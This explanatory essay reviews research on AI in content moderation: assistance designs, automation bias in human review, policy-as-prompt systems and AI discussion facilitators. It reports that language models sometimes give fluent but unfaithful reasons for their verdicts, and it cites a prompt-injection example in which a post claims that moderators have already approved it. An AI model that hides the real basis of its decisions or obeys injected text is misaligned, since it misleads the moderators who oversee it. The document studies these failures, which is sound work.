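A 2026 study compared the two approaches among ordinary users reporting illegal posts. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires such reports to be adequately substantiated, and few users know enough criminal law to do that easily. The researchers recruited 489 people in Germany and included 450 in the analysis, 150 in each of three groups: one with no help, one with recommend-and-justify assistance, and one with evaluative assistance. Everyone looked through a simulated feed of 12 posts and used a reporting form modelled on Facebook's,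 which lists provisions of German law. The illegal posts, based on German court cases, included an offer of opioids without a prescription and a call to burn down offices.

Each person in the two assisted groups reported two illegal posts. The AI was right about one, and the researchers had made it wrong about the other. The table shows how many people chose the correct legal provision.

| | Recommend-and-justify assistance | Evaluative assistance |
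|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median decision time, AI right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Evaluative assistance improved accuracy by 28 percentage points when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, recommend-and-justify assistance did 4.7 points better, a difference that could be due to chance. However, a test allowing a margin of five points did not establish that the two approaches were equally accurate in that case.

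When the AI was wrong, the evaluative display gave stronger arguments for the incorrect provision than for its rivals, yet people resisted the error. But some of the rival provisions had only minimal or placeholder text, which may have made participants suspicious. A real system that misinterpreted a post might produce long arguments for every option, leaving people without that clue.

### Why near misses are the most misleading

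The researchers tested three kinds of error. For example, a post that urges readers to smash up laboratories at dawn is public incitement to crime. A *near miss* would be suggesting a closely related provision, such as disturbing the public peace by threatening offences. An *overbreadth* error would be suggesting a category that covers too much, such as forming a criminal organisation. An *out-of-scope* error would be suggesting something irrelevant, such as violating someone's privacy by taking photographs.

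Near misses reduced accuracy the most. The odds of choosing the correct provision were about ten times higher after an out-of-scope error than after a near miss. This is probably because people reject a suggestion when they notice a mismatch, and the mismatch in a near miss is hard to notice. The post about laboratories does contain a threat, so a justification that mentions the threat is accurate but incomplete. Readers can easily tell that a justification about photographs is wrong, because the post has no photograph.

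Evaluative assistance helped most with near misses, probably because it put the correct provision next to the tempting one. It helped much less with out-of-scope errors, which people usually caught anyway. The recommendation to remove Ruth's post resembles a near miss. Her post contains the word "idiot" and mentions Dana, and a moderator has to consider another reading to see that the conclusion is wrong.

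Better choices did not lead to better reasoning in the written reports. Two trained coders rated the reasons participants gave for their reports and found no reliable difference between the two kinds of assistance, or between either kind and no help. The largest gap was 0.17 on a five-point scale. The researchers suggest that seeing competing arguments helps people change their choice but not build a case. The reporting form asked everyone for the relevant legal elements, which may also have raised the quality of all the reports.

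Evaluative assistance did not make people's demands more moderate either. After overbreadth errors, 44 of the 48 people with evaluative assistance chose a severe measure, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 44 of the 54 with recommend-and-justify assistance, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers treat these choices as a sign of excessive removal, which is debatable because the posts were illegal.

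The accuracy analysis compares only the two assisted groups, so it cannot show whether either kind of assistance is better than none, or whether the 46 per cent who resisted a wrong recommendation would have done better alone.

### How accurate the AI has to be

Which kind of assistance produces more correct answers depends on how often the AI is right. Let p be the share of cases in which it is. From the results above, the expected accuracy is

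recommend-and-justify: 0.867p + 0.460(1 − p)

evaluative: 0.820p + 0.740(1 − p)

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the advantage of evaluative assistance:

0.280(1 − p) − 0.047p = 0.280 − 0.327p

The difference in correct answers is zero when p, the proportion of the time the AI is right, is 0.280/0.327, or about 0.86. Below that, evaluative assistance gives more correct answers overall. With an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, it would add about 51 correct answers per 1,000 reports. With one that is right 95 per cent of the time, it would give about 31 fewer.

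The break-even point is much less certain than this calculation suggests. With 150 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4.7-point difference runs from about 13 points in favour of recommend-and-justify assistance to about 3.5 points in favour of evaluative assistance. The break-even point falls to about 68 per cent at the first extreme, while at the second, evaluative assistance is better however accurate the AI is. The 28-point difference is also uncertain.

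The result also depends on the mix of errors. The experiment used the three types of error in roughly equal numbers, but a capable model probably makes few wildly irrelevant suggestions and many near misses. If so, evaluative assistance would be useful at higher levels of AI accuracy than the calculation suggests.

Time may matter more than accuracy when there are many posts to review. The median time was about half a minute longer with evaluative assistance, and the Snapchat moderators spent only 18 seconds on an entire post. The researchers propose reserving evaluative assistance for uncertain or risky cases, such as when the model has low confidence or the user's choice conflicts with its suggestion.

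The calculation also leaves out Ruth's problem, because every post it covers was illegal. Participants could choose the wrong law but could not condemn an innocent person. The researchers also excluded some participants for reporting harmless posts. The classifier in the earlier example was right about only 90 of the 288 posts it flagged, or 31 per cent, far below 86 per cent. Deciding whether a post breaks any rule is a different task from choosing between laws, so the result may not carry over, even though the classifier's low accuracy might seem to favour evaluative assistance.

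### Reasons written by a language model

An explanation can be correct without being faithful to how the model made its decision. Suppose a model flags Tom's post mainly because he writes in dialect, but gives his insult to Dana as the reason. The post does contain the insult, so the moderator is right to approve its removal. But the next person who writes in dialect may lose a post without having insulted anyone, and the moderator could not have learned of that risk from the explanation. None of the three experiments could detect this fault, because they tested whether people reached the right answer.

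Good evidence shows that language models sometimes give reasons like this. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Turpin and colleagues, who gave models questions designed to reveal social stereotypes and had them write out their reasoning. The models often chose the stereotyped answer and justified it without mentioning the feature that had influenced them. Lanham and colleagues tested how much models' answers depended on their written reasoning. This varied with the task, and larger models often relied on it less. These experiments used models that are now several years old, so they do not show how often current models do this.

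The experiments in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* give a model a fixed decision and ask it only to justify that decision. A platform does much the same when a classifier flags a post and a separate language model writes the explanation. Unless the platform gives the language model evidence of what triggered the classifier, the explanation can only be a guess.

An AI system may explain a wrong decision fluently. *Explain the Flag* (2026) presents a system that detects and explains hate speech in English, French and Greek. Annotators rated its explanations, and in English and French the average ratings for content and fluency were around four out of five or higher. When the system had misclassified a text, the content ratings fell, but the writing often remained fluent. These explanations tended to add details that supported the mistake, some of them irrelevant, and occasionally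 exaggerated how toxic the text was.

The lower content ratings are mildly encouraging because they show that people can recognise a weak justification. But the annotators' job was to assess explanations, whereas a moderator with a long queue may only glance at them, and the extra detail could make a bad recommendation look well supported.

### Testing whether the reason is the real one

One way to test a model's reasons is to ask for them again. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) includes an example in which a model classified a text as toxic and listed its reasons. When asked whether it needed more reasons from the text, the model answered that it did not. When asked about information from outside the text, it again described its reasons as sufficient, but then added others, including an accusation of victim blaming. Either victim blaming had influenced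 the verdict and the original list was incomplete, or the model supplied a new reason only because it was asked for one.

Inconsistency is therefore a warning sign, but consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that flagged Tom for his dialect could give the insult as its reason every time.

In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) present a set of measures for evaluating explanations of hate-speech decisions and apply it to six datasets. One measure checks whether the words quoted in an explanation are faithful to the text and causally connected to the verdict. The others check whether the explanation states a clear conclusion, identifies the group under attack and is logically consistent. Hu and Lee report that the measures reveal failures that ordinary accuracy scores miss.

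The scores also agreed strongly with human evaluations. This supports the measures of clarity and logic more than the measure of cause, because a person who reads an explanation cannot see what produced the verdict. Testing the cause requires changing the input and checking whether the verdict changes, as in the earlier test of deleting "idiot" from Ruth's post. This test is limited when an explanation depends on context or an implied stereotype, since there may be no single word to delete.

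### Giving the model the written policy

Operators of many newer moderation systems write the policy in ordinary language and give it to a language model together with the post, rather than having the system learn a community's rules from past removals. This approach is called *policy-as-prompt*. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Meta's Llama Guard takes a list of safety categories and labels posts as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and produces both a decision and an explanation.

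The moderators of the town's forum could write, "No personal attacks. Quoting an insult in order to object to it is allowed." If the model followed the second sentence, Ruth's post would stay up. The moderators would not have to retrain the model, and an explanation could cite the rule itself.

Neumann and colleagues argue that writing a rule into a prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. The company that developed the model may have given it instructions that take priority over the forum's policy, and these may conflict with what the community wants. If the developer's instructions made the model strict about insults in any context, it might ignore the forum's exception for quotations and still cite the forum's rule against personal attacks. Users can also attempt *prompt injection*, which means putting text in a post that the model treats as an instruction. For example,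 someone might end an insult with a sentence saying that the moderators have already approved it.

Their other objections concern the community. Volunteer moderators learn about their members by applying the rules, discussing difficult cases and revising the wording. If a model takes over that work, moderators may lose the knowledge they need to write good rules. They may also start to phrase the rules to suit the model, or keep the prompt secret so that users cannot exploit it, which would prevent members from reading the policy that governs them.

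Neumann and colleagues make their argument without an experiment, so they do not show how often these problems occur. Human moderators also apply written rules inconsistently, and a model that sometimes ignores an exception might still treat Ruth more predictably than a tired volunteer would. The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. A model cannot be held to account for a removal, and Neumann and colleagues conclude that it should only assist people or add to their deliberations. Wrong advice from the model could then make the moderator's decisions worse, as it did for the people Zhang and colleagues studied.

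Neumann and colleagues recommend sensitivity analyses, which test how changes to a prompt affect a model's decisions. These analyses could also help check the model's explanations. The forum's moderators could submit Ruth's post with the full policy, then without the exception for quotations, and finally without any rule against personal attacks. If the model still recommended removal in the last case and cited the missing rule, its explanation would be unfaithful. If the recommendation changed as expected each time, the moderators would have some reason to believe that the policy was influencing it. They would need to repeat the test on many posts, and again whenever the developer updated the model.

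## What human review catches and what it misses

A large platform cannot have a person check every post, so its designers must decide which of an AI system's judgments a person will see. In a common arrangement, the classifier gives each post a confidence score, and the designers set two thresholds. The platform automatically removes posts that score above the upper threshold and leaves up those that score below the lower one. Posts in between go into a queue for a reviewer.

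This saves reviewers' time for doubtful cases, but it only works if the system's very high and very low scores are usually right. In the earlier example, the toxicity classifier gave Ruth's objection to the word "idiot" a score of 0.95. With an upper threshold of 0.9, the platform would remove her post without review, although a moderator would probably have spotted the mistake within seconds. A post that relies on a stereotype but contains no hostile words might score 0.1 and stay up, also without review.

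Reducing the lower threshold catches more violations but also puts more wrongly flagged posts in the review queue. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), a study of people who check an AI system's video annotations, calls a system "restrained" if it is tuned to avoid wrong suggestions and "zealous" if it is tuned to avoid omissions. A zealous moderation system makes sense only if reviewers reliably dismiss its wrong flags.

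### How workload and deference weaken review

In an illustrative set of 100,000 posts, 2,000 break the rules. A classifier detects 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the 98,000 acceptable posts, which gives 1,800 correct flags and 2,940 wrong ones. Reviewers cannot find the other 200 violations because those posts never enter the review queue.

If a platform removes a flagged post only after a reviewer approves the removal, and she approves every correct flag, the number of innocent posts removed depends on how many wrong flags she rejects.

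| Share of wrong flags overturned | Innocent posts removed | Innocent posts as a share of all removals |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 588 | 25% |
| 50% | 1,470 | 45% |
| None | 2,940 | 62% |

A reviewer who overturns half of the wrong flags may be just as capable as one who overturns 80 per cent. She may trust the system in close cases or be short of time. At 30 seconds a post, the queue takes 39.5 hours, about a working week for one person. If the platform gives her one eight-hour day, she can spend about six seconds on each post, or examine about one in five properly and approve the rest without checking them.

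Automatic removal shortens the review queue, but it also removes some posts that reviewers would have saved. If a platform removes the 1,500 highest-scoring posts without review, the queue falls from 39.5 hours to 27. If 75 of those posts were wrongly flagged, a reviewer who overturns 80 per cent of wrong flags would have saved 60 of them, while one who overturns half would have saved about 38. A platform therefore appears to lose less by abandoning review when its reviewers are less careful.

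### Which mistakes reviewers notice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on how people check AI suggestions, with 2,784 online workers in the United States. In a task unrelated to moderation, each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and checked statements such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers had prepared the statements, so they knew which were wrong.

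How often workers noticed an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31 per cent of errors that required them to apply the written rules about which figures counted, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. One statement was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction, and only 21 per cent of workers judged it correctly.

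Spotting a wrong flag often takes the same kind of rule-based judgment. To clear Ruth's post, for example, a moderator has to apply the forum's exception for quoted insults. If reviewers caught only 31 per cent of the wrong flags in the illustrative queue, about 2,030 innocent posts would come down. Moderators know their own rules much better than these workers knew emissions accounting, so they would probably catch more.

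The researchers also varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. Half of the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a statement. These workers rejected fewer statements, so they let more errors through but also left more correct statements alone. They were 68 per cent accurate, compared with 66 per cent for the other workers, and this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. In moderation, this greater deference to the AI would mean that more posts come down, both innocent and abusive.

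Workers who first saw three wrong statements were not measurably more alert afterwards than those who first saw three correct ones. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not measurably improve accuracy either, though the bonus was small and the workers may already have been trying their best.

Workers' attitudes to AI seemed to matter more. Those with a favourable view missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct statements but were still more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes for fewer than half of the workers and could not assign them at random, so sceptics may have differed from the others in other ways. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions helped or harmed accuracy.

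Professionals may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where experts did show the bias on realistic tasks, the evidence was much weaker. But most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions, and the difficulty of predicting may explain some of the difference.

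### When a suggestion changes whom the reviewer believes

Reviewers have biases of their own, and AI suggestions might reduce some of them. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with disputes between consumers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese site for reviewing restaurants, hotels and other local services. The researchers made altered versions of each of 100 real disputes. Most versions added one cue to one side's statement, such as an appeal to the platform's rules, a threat or an offer of compensation.

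Fifty people each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale, from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer. Half of them also saw suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, but the researchers had written these based on the verdicts and reasons given by the site's human moderators.

Without suggestions, five cues shifted judgments towards the merchant: citing rules, threatening punishment, mentioning compensation, using expert language and writing more. Some of these cues helped the merchant even when the consumer used them. In interviews, one participant took a merchant's offer of compensation as a sign of sincerity, while another called a consumer's request for a discount unreasonable.

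Li and colleagues report that the suggestions reduced the biases triggered by threats, compensation, expert language and length. They also report that the suggestions strengthened the bias triggered by citing rules and introduced a new one triggered by citing authorities, even though the citations were empty links. One participant assumed that the AI had verified the citations and so trusted them more.

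The evidence for these two harmful effects is weak, because it comes from separate tests within each group. Citing an authority had a significant effect among people with suggestions (p = 0.003) and narrowly missed significance among those without (p = 0.061). The published effect sizes imply similar average shifts of about 0.30 and 0.26 points. When the researchers compared the two groups directly, they found no significant difference for citing authorities (p = 0.916) or rules (p = 0.602).

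Even the evidence that suggestions reduce bias is limited. Of 11 direct comparisons between the groups, only the one for threats was significant (p = 0.014). If the tests were independent and the suggestions had no effect, there would still be a 43 per cent chance of at least one significant result.

The paper's tables contain 71 tests, so chance alone would make three or four of them significant. There were 26 significant results, although many reuse the same judgments. The bias towards merchants is therefore probably real, but the suggestions' effect on it is uncertain.

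The sample also limits what the study can show, since each group had only 25 people, all from China, who judged one kind of dispute from one site. Meituan, a Chinese platform company, helped fund the research and employed some of the researchers. The suggestions were unusually good because they came from the combined judgments of human moderators, so the study provides little evidence about how people respond to bad ones.

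### Whether a signature can make matters worse

A reviewer who approves almost everything will still catch a few errors, but Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that requiring her signature can do harm. Some of the 41 policy documents Green examined restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. An agency can get around such a restriction by having someone sign off on the algorithm's decisions without examining them. Other policies require human discretion or "meaningful" oversight, but Green finds little evidence that people can provide the protection these policies promise.

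People may trust an algorithm too much or override it for bad reasons. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often rejected algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. They also often treated Black defendants more punitively than white defendants with the same risk score.

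Green's second argument is that the promise of human oversight makes a flawed system look acceptable. Policymakers who would otherwise have to fix or abandon the system can point to the person who makes the final decision. That person can take the blame when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

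The illustrative queue shows how this could happen in moderation. Without reviewers, the platform's managers might choose a strict threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable posts, so 980 innocent posts would come down. With reviewers, they feel safe using a threshold that wrongly flags 3 per cent. If the reviewers overturn half of the wrong flags, 1,470 innocent posts come down, which is 490 more than with no review at all. Reviewers would have to overturn two thirds of the wrong flags to bring the number back down to 980. The platform would also catch more abuse, which might justify some of the extra mistakes, but its managers could not credit human review with protecting innocent users.

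The main reply to Green is that human review can work under the right conditions. Green cites one such case, in Allegheny County, where child welfare staff were able to override many of a screening algorithm's errors. Evidence of automation bias is also weaker among experts doing realistic tasks, which supports this reply.

Part of Green's argument also applies less well to moderation. Governments often adopt algorithms because they predict outcomes better than people do, which leaves people checking a system that outperforms them. But judging Ruth's post doesn't require a prediction, and a moderator who reads the whole thread has context that a classifier given only one post lacks. This advantage is smaller when the AI system can process the thread too.

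Green is still right that operators should improve a system or stop using it if people need to overturn a large share of its decisions. A reviewer who has six seconds per post and did not choose the threshold or the size of the queue should not be the only one held responsible for the result.

### Making review more than a formality

A reviewer needs the power to refuse, but the judges in Green's examples had that power and often used it badly, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how well review works. Some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decisions are effectively automated. A platform that followed it too literally could encourage reviewers to reject correct flags to look independent.

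How much work a refusal takes also matters. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override its algorithm. The emissions experiment suggests that such requirements make people accept more recommendations, whether right or wrong, although the county's staff still overrode many errors. A platform could require the same amount of work to accept a recommendation as to reject it. Alternatively, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

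Training helps with some aspects of automation bias but does not eliminate it, according to research Green cites. The evidence on giving people more time is mixed. In the emissions experiment, time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After the researchers accounted for workers' other characteristics, slower workers did catch more errors, but they also rejected more correct statements. Workers chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an AI system's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. Doubling the time per post to a minute would bring the illustrative queue to 79 hours.

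Asking reviewers to make a preliminary judgment before they see the AI's recommendation has better support. Green cites experiments in which this improved the decisions people made with algorithms. This is harder in a moderation queue, because reviewers know that the system flagged every post in it. The platform could hide which posts were flagged by mixing in one randomly chosen unflagged post for every flagged one. That would add 39.5 hours of work, and the extra posts would contain only about 10 of the 200 violations the classifier missed. Evaluative assistance, which sets out arguments for several answers, is another way to make reviewers think before they accept a recommendation.

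Planted test cases would at least show how much a reviewer defers to the AI. Beck and colleagues propose placing them throughout a task but did not test the idea. Suppose a platform hides 100 wrongly flagged posts in the queue, which take a reviewer 50 minutes to check, and she overturns 50 of them. Her true overturn rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent, which is precise enough to tell her apart from a colleague who overturns 80 per cent.

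The planted cases must be as hard as the real ones. If someone had tested the emissions workers only with confused digits, the 82 per cent success rate would have hidden their trouble with the rules. The platform also needs to be sure of the right answers, which is hard when experienced moderators disagree about a post.

A second reviewer can check a random sample of real decisions instead. The reviewer who overturns half of the wrong flags approves 3,270 removals, and a colleague could check a tenth of them in less than three hours. If the colleague judged them all correctly, she would find that about 45 per cent were mistakes. She could restore the roughly 147 innocent posts in her sample, but the other 1,323 would stay down unless the platform acted on her findings.

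Sampling is especially useful for automatic removals because it exposes errors that the AI made with high confidence and that never enter the review queue. The colleague who rechecks a sampled case should make her own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation or the original decision. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people can overstate the quality of their work if the same AI suggestions influenced all of them.

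The AI system could also criticise a person's judgment. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, tested this in an experiment based on Community Notes, a programme on X (formerly Twitter). Users write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts. A note appears only after raters with differing perspectives have found it helpful. This takes 26 hours on average, and only 13.55 per cent of posts with a proposed note ever display one.

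The researchers asked 893 Democrats and Republicans in the United States to write notes about political posts. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then argued against each note, supported it or rephrased it, and the writers revised their notes. Another 1,354 people rated the original and revised notes for helpfulness.

Writers were least likely to use feedback that argued with them. When they did use it, their notes were more likely to improve, and Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that this kind of feedback brought the largest gains. However, its estimated advantage over supportive feedback depended on the raters' party. With Republican raters, the estimated link in log-odds between using the feedback and improving the note was 3.8 for argumentative feedback and 2.2 for supportive feedback. With Democratic raters, the estimates were almost identical, at 3.71 and 3.66.

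The researchers assigned the type of feedback at random, but the writers decided how much of it to use. More careful writers may have used more of the feedback and also made better revisions for other reasons. The researchers measured use by how similar the final note was to the feedback, so a writer could score highly by copying GPT-4's sentences without thinking about its argument. The raters judged helpfulness, which is not the same as accuracy.

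A moderation system could adapt the method by asking a moderator to record her decision and reason before the AI responds. If she wrote that Ruth had made a personal attack, the AI could point out that Ruth was quoting Tom. She could still ignore the objection, as many of the note writers did. As with evaluative assistance, the extra reading time would probably limit the method to difficult cases.

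## Human control over an AI that joins the conversation

Suppose the town's forum has an AI facilitator, and a moderator must approve each message it writes. At 7:10 Tom calls Dana an idiot. Within seconds the AI drafts a reply: "Dana, which hours matter most for the bakery? Tom, when does your daughter ride to school?" The moderator opens the draft at 8:00. By then Dana has called Tom a fanatic and three other people have taken sides, so asking about hours would look as if nobody had read the thread.

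A delay matters less for removing a post than for sending a message. Tom's post still breaks the rule against personal attacks at eight, even if more people have read it by then, but a message that would have helped at ten past seven may be useless or irritating fifty minutes later.

Removal decisions also come closer to having a right answer, because the moderator can compare the post with a rule. Several different messages might help Dana and Tom, and saying nothing might help too. Planted test cases are therefore harder to use for checking a moderator's approvals, because only a plainly bad draft has a clear right answer.

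A message also changes the discussion that follows, so the moderator can't see how the thread would have gone without it. If Dana answers calmly, she may have been about to calm down anyway.

An AI that joins a discussion decides whether to speak, what to say and whom to address. People can control each decision by setting rules beforehand, approving individual messages or leaving the choice to the participants.

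| Decision | Rules set beforehand | Approval of each message | Choice by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to speak | Triggers, a limit on messages, a minimum gap between them | A moderator discards a needless draft | Members call on the facilitator or mute it |
| What to say | Permitted and forbidden kinds of message | A moderator edits the draft | A speaker accepts or refuses a rewording |
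| Whom to address | Public or private by default | A moderator changes the recipient | A member agrees to a private chat |

### Whether to speak

Requiring a moderator to approve the AI's drafts gives her only partial control over when it speaks. She can discard a needless draft, but she has nothing to review when the AI stays silent. If it overlooks a participant's question about parking, she won't learn of it from her review queue.

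Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or not to Facilitate*, compared when people and language models would intervene in a discussion. They showed ten raters excerpts of six consecutive comments from online forums, formal debates, broadcasts and other recorded conversations. The raters scored, from 1 to 5, whether they would step in to encourage something, step in to discourage something, or leave the discussion alone. Six openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did the same.

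Most raters would have stayed out of most discussions. The models would have joined in far more often, particularly to encourage people. In 36 of the 721 excerpts analysed, no rater agreed with the models' majority decision. The five most extreme cases all involved people telling stories rather than quarrelling. In one, the speakers exchanged anecdotes about work, education and the changing roles of men and women. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that the models treated such neutral talk as a chance to give praise.

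The size of the gap is uncertain. The raters were computational social scientists who had practised classifying facilitators' tactics, and professional facilitators might step in more often. The raters also flagged roughly 41 per cent of the approximately 1,224 excerpts as malformed, which left 721. The scoring may also have overstated how often the models would intervene. The researchers counted any score of 3 or more for encouraging or discouraging as a decision to intervene, even if the score for leaving the discussion alone was higher. A model that hedged by giving every option a 3 would therefore be counted as intervening.

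The raters also disagreed with each other. When the researchers secretly repeated some excerpts, eight of the ten raters gave the same answer every time, so carelessness does not explain much of the disagreement. For an excerpt about political correctness and the First World War, half of the raters wanted to encourage and half to discourage. The comments included both polite hedging and signs of a coming fight, and the raters seem to have reacted to different parts. Two conscientious moderators could also make opposite decisions about the same draft.

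A second test used records of real facilitated discussions. Given a comment and up to three earlier ones, a program had to predict whether a facilitator had spoken next. The researchers compared the six language models with classifiers they had trained for the task from ModernBERT, a smaller model that sorts text instead of writing it.

| Model | Share of facilitators' interventions it predicted | Share of its predicted interventions that were right |
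|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 98.6% | 31.6% |
| Llama 8B | 67.7% | 31.3% |
| ModernBERT classifiers | 55.5% | 40.0% |
| Llama 70B | 19.7% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 10.5% | 23.6% |

OLMo 7B predicted an intervention almost every time, while Qwen 32B hardly ever did. In the first test, the same models as a group had been too inclined to intervene, so this inclination probably depends partly on how the question is asked. Because OLMo 7B almost always predicted an intervention, its score of 31.6 per cent is close to what a program would get by always intervening. The classifiers were more consistent, but their 40 per cent is not far above that.

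Suppose facilitators would speak at 32 of 100 moments. An AI as accurate as the classifiers would draft about 44 messages, 18 of them at moments when a facilitator would have spoken. A moderator who agreed with the facilitators would have to discard the other 26, and she would never see the 14 moments that the AI missed.

Raising the confidence threshold above which the AI speaks would not help much either. Tsirmpas and colleagues found that as the threshold rose, the classifiers quickly predicted fewer of the real interventions, while the share of their predictions that were correct hardly changed. The AI would interrupt less often, but its interruptions would be about as badly timed as before.

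Some of these errors may be harmless, since the records count almost everything a facilitator says as an intervention, including "Thank you Joe". The records also show only when facilitators spoke, not whether it helped.

Fixed limits offer protection that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a project page that lists Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker as collaborators, describes a facilitator for live text conversations between two people who disagree. It may speak only after a trigger, such as a dismissive remark, an unsupported claim, or a stretch in which both people just repeat their views. It stays silent if they have already resolved the disagreement. It can send only a few messages per session and must wait for at least eight participant messages before speaking again.

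In a thread of 40 posts, the waiting rule alone would limit the AI to about five messages, even if the model tried to post at every opportunity. But the AI may use up its turn too early. Any rebuttal or counter-argument can also trigger a response, so the facilitator could reply to a mild disagreement at the tenth post and then have to stay silent when Tom insults Dana at the twelfth. The project's live experiment was still running when its developers described it, so they had no results on whether these rules improve conversations.

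### What to say

A moderator can judge a draft more easily if she knows how the AI understood the argument. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) divides mediation into two tasks, which would let her see this. In the *judgment* task, a language model identifies unfair claims, emotional triggers and the points where the conflict escalated. In the *steering* task, it writes a message to calm people down and bring them back to the source of their disagreement.

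If the model's judgment was that Ruth escalated the quarrel by repeating the word "idiot", a moderator could reject that judgment before reading the message. But in this design the model may or may not use its judgment when it writes the message. If it doesn't, a moderator could approve a sensible judgment that had no influence on the draft and so would not faithfully explain it.

The researchers tested twelve models on quarrels from Reddit. They began with 1,834 posts about subjects such as games, religion and sport, and kept the 737 whose comments contained suitable arguments. For each conversation, three language models proposed principles of good mediation, a fourth merged the lists, and people checked the result. Another language model then scored each mediator's output from 1 to 10 against those principles.

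The average scores ranged only from 7.81 to 8.41. GPT-5 scored 8.21, the same as Qwen3-4B, a far smaller open model, although Li and colleagues conclude that commercial models clearly outperformed openly available ones. Some of the commercial models may also have had an advantage because they belonged to the model families that had proposed the principles.

All the evidence about what happened after the mediator's messages comes from simulated users. A language model wrote the replies, so no one who was actually angry read the messages. Li and colleagues report that mediation reduced toxicity, but their published results compare six mediators with one another and include no figure for the same threads without a mediator. The toxicity measure ranged from about 25 to 40 across the six, while the measure of argumentativeness barely varied.

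The researchers compared the AI messages with messages from an earlier dataset, written by trained annotators acting as mediators. The human mediators asked more questions and more often addressed people as "you". The AI messages contained fewer hostile words but were much longer and harder to read, so a moderator approving AI drafts might spend much of her time shortening them.

Bruns (2024), in *Impacts of Human and AI Moderation on Democratic Listening Online*, summarises a conference talk by Shota Gelovani about 40 live half-hour online discussions of climate change. Listening improved somewhat when either a human or an AI moderator encouraged it, and very slightly more with the AI. Bruns gives no effect sizes, so this is only weak evidence that Li and colleagues' optimism might hold outside a simulation.

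Cautious wording will not suit every case. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of how people behave after a moderator removes their post, reports that long explanations and direct personal address can help in routine cases but backfire after serious violations. Friendly and emotionally emphatic messages worked best in those serious cases. Only 33 of the 480 wording effects the researchers tested remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests, so these findings do not give moderators fixed rules.

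People may also judge the same message differently when told that a machine wrote it. In a survey experiment for *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, participants read invented quarrels followed by a facilitator's message. The researchers labelled the same message as coming from either an AI or a human, and participants rated the supposed AI as less warm and less competent. They preferred messages that acknowledged feelings, connected the two positions or encouraged each side to see the other's perspective. Messages about what other people do or what the community expects did worst, which is a problem for a forum whose AI mainly reminds people of the rules. But the participants were onlookers, and those who had already encountered the AI facilitator were less averse to it.

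### What a moderator needs to know before she approves

A moderator who doesn't have time to read a long dispute may rely on an AI summary. Wikipedia is a useful place to test this because its contributors argue at length about sources and share detailed rules. Cho and colleagues held 14 interviews with contributors. In each, the contributor read a real dispute while thinking aloud, wrote a summary of it, and then reviewed an AI-generated one.

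The interviews revealed 13 elements that contributors considered important for understanding a dispute, including usernames, assessments of sources, editors' behaviour and rule violations. The AI summaries often missed elements specific to the community. For example, a summary might report that two editors disagree over whether to include a claim, but omit that one of them has been adding the same weak source for a week. A moderator who read only that summary could approve a message that treated both editors as equally reasonable.

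The interviews cannot show how often that would happen, because the 14 people interviewed discussed summaries but did not use them to mediate. The interviews do suggest that a moderator should be able to open the original posts from the summary. Cho and colleagues have since built a prototype that displays a Wikipedia discussion alongside several kinds of summary and a list of the discussion's links. They are interviewing contributors about how they use it.

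Dana and Tom may have had an older quarrel that doesn't appear even in the original posts. A moderator who has known them for years may remember it. This is the best reason to ask her before the AI intervenes.

### Whom to address

A public message lets everyone see what the AI is doing, but it can humiliate the person it concerns. Sending it privately avoids this, but then the rest of the group can't tell whether the AI is treating people fairly.

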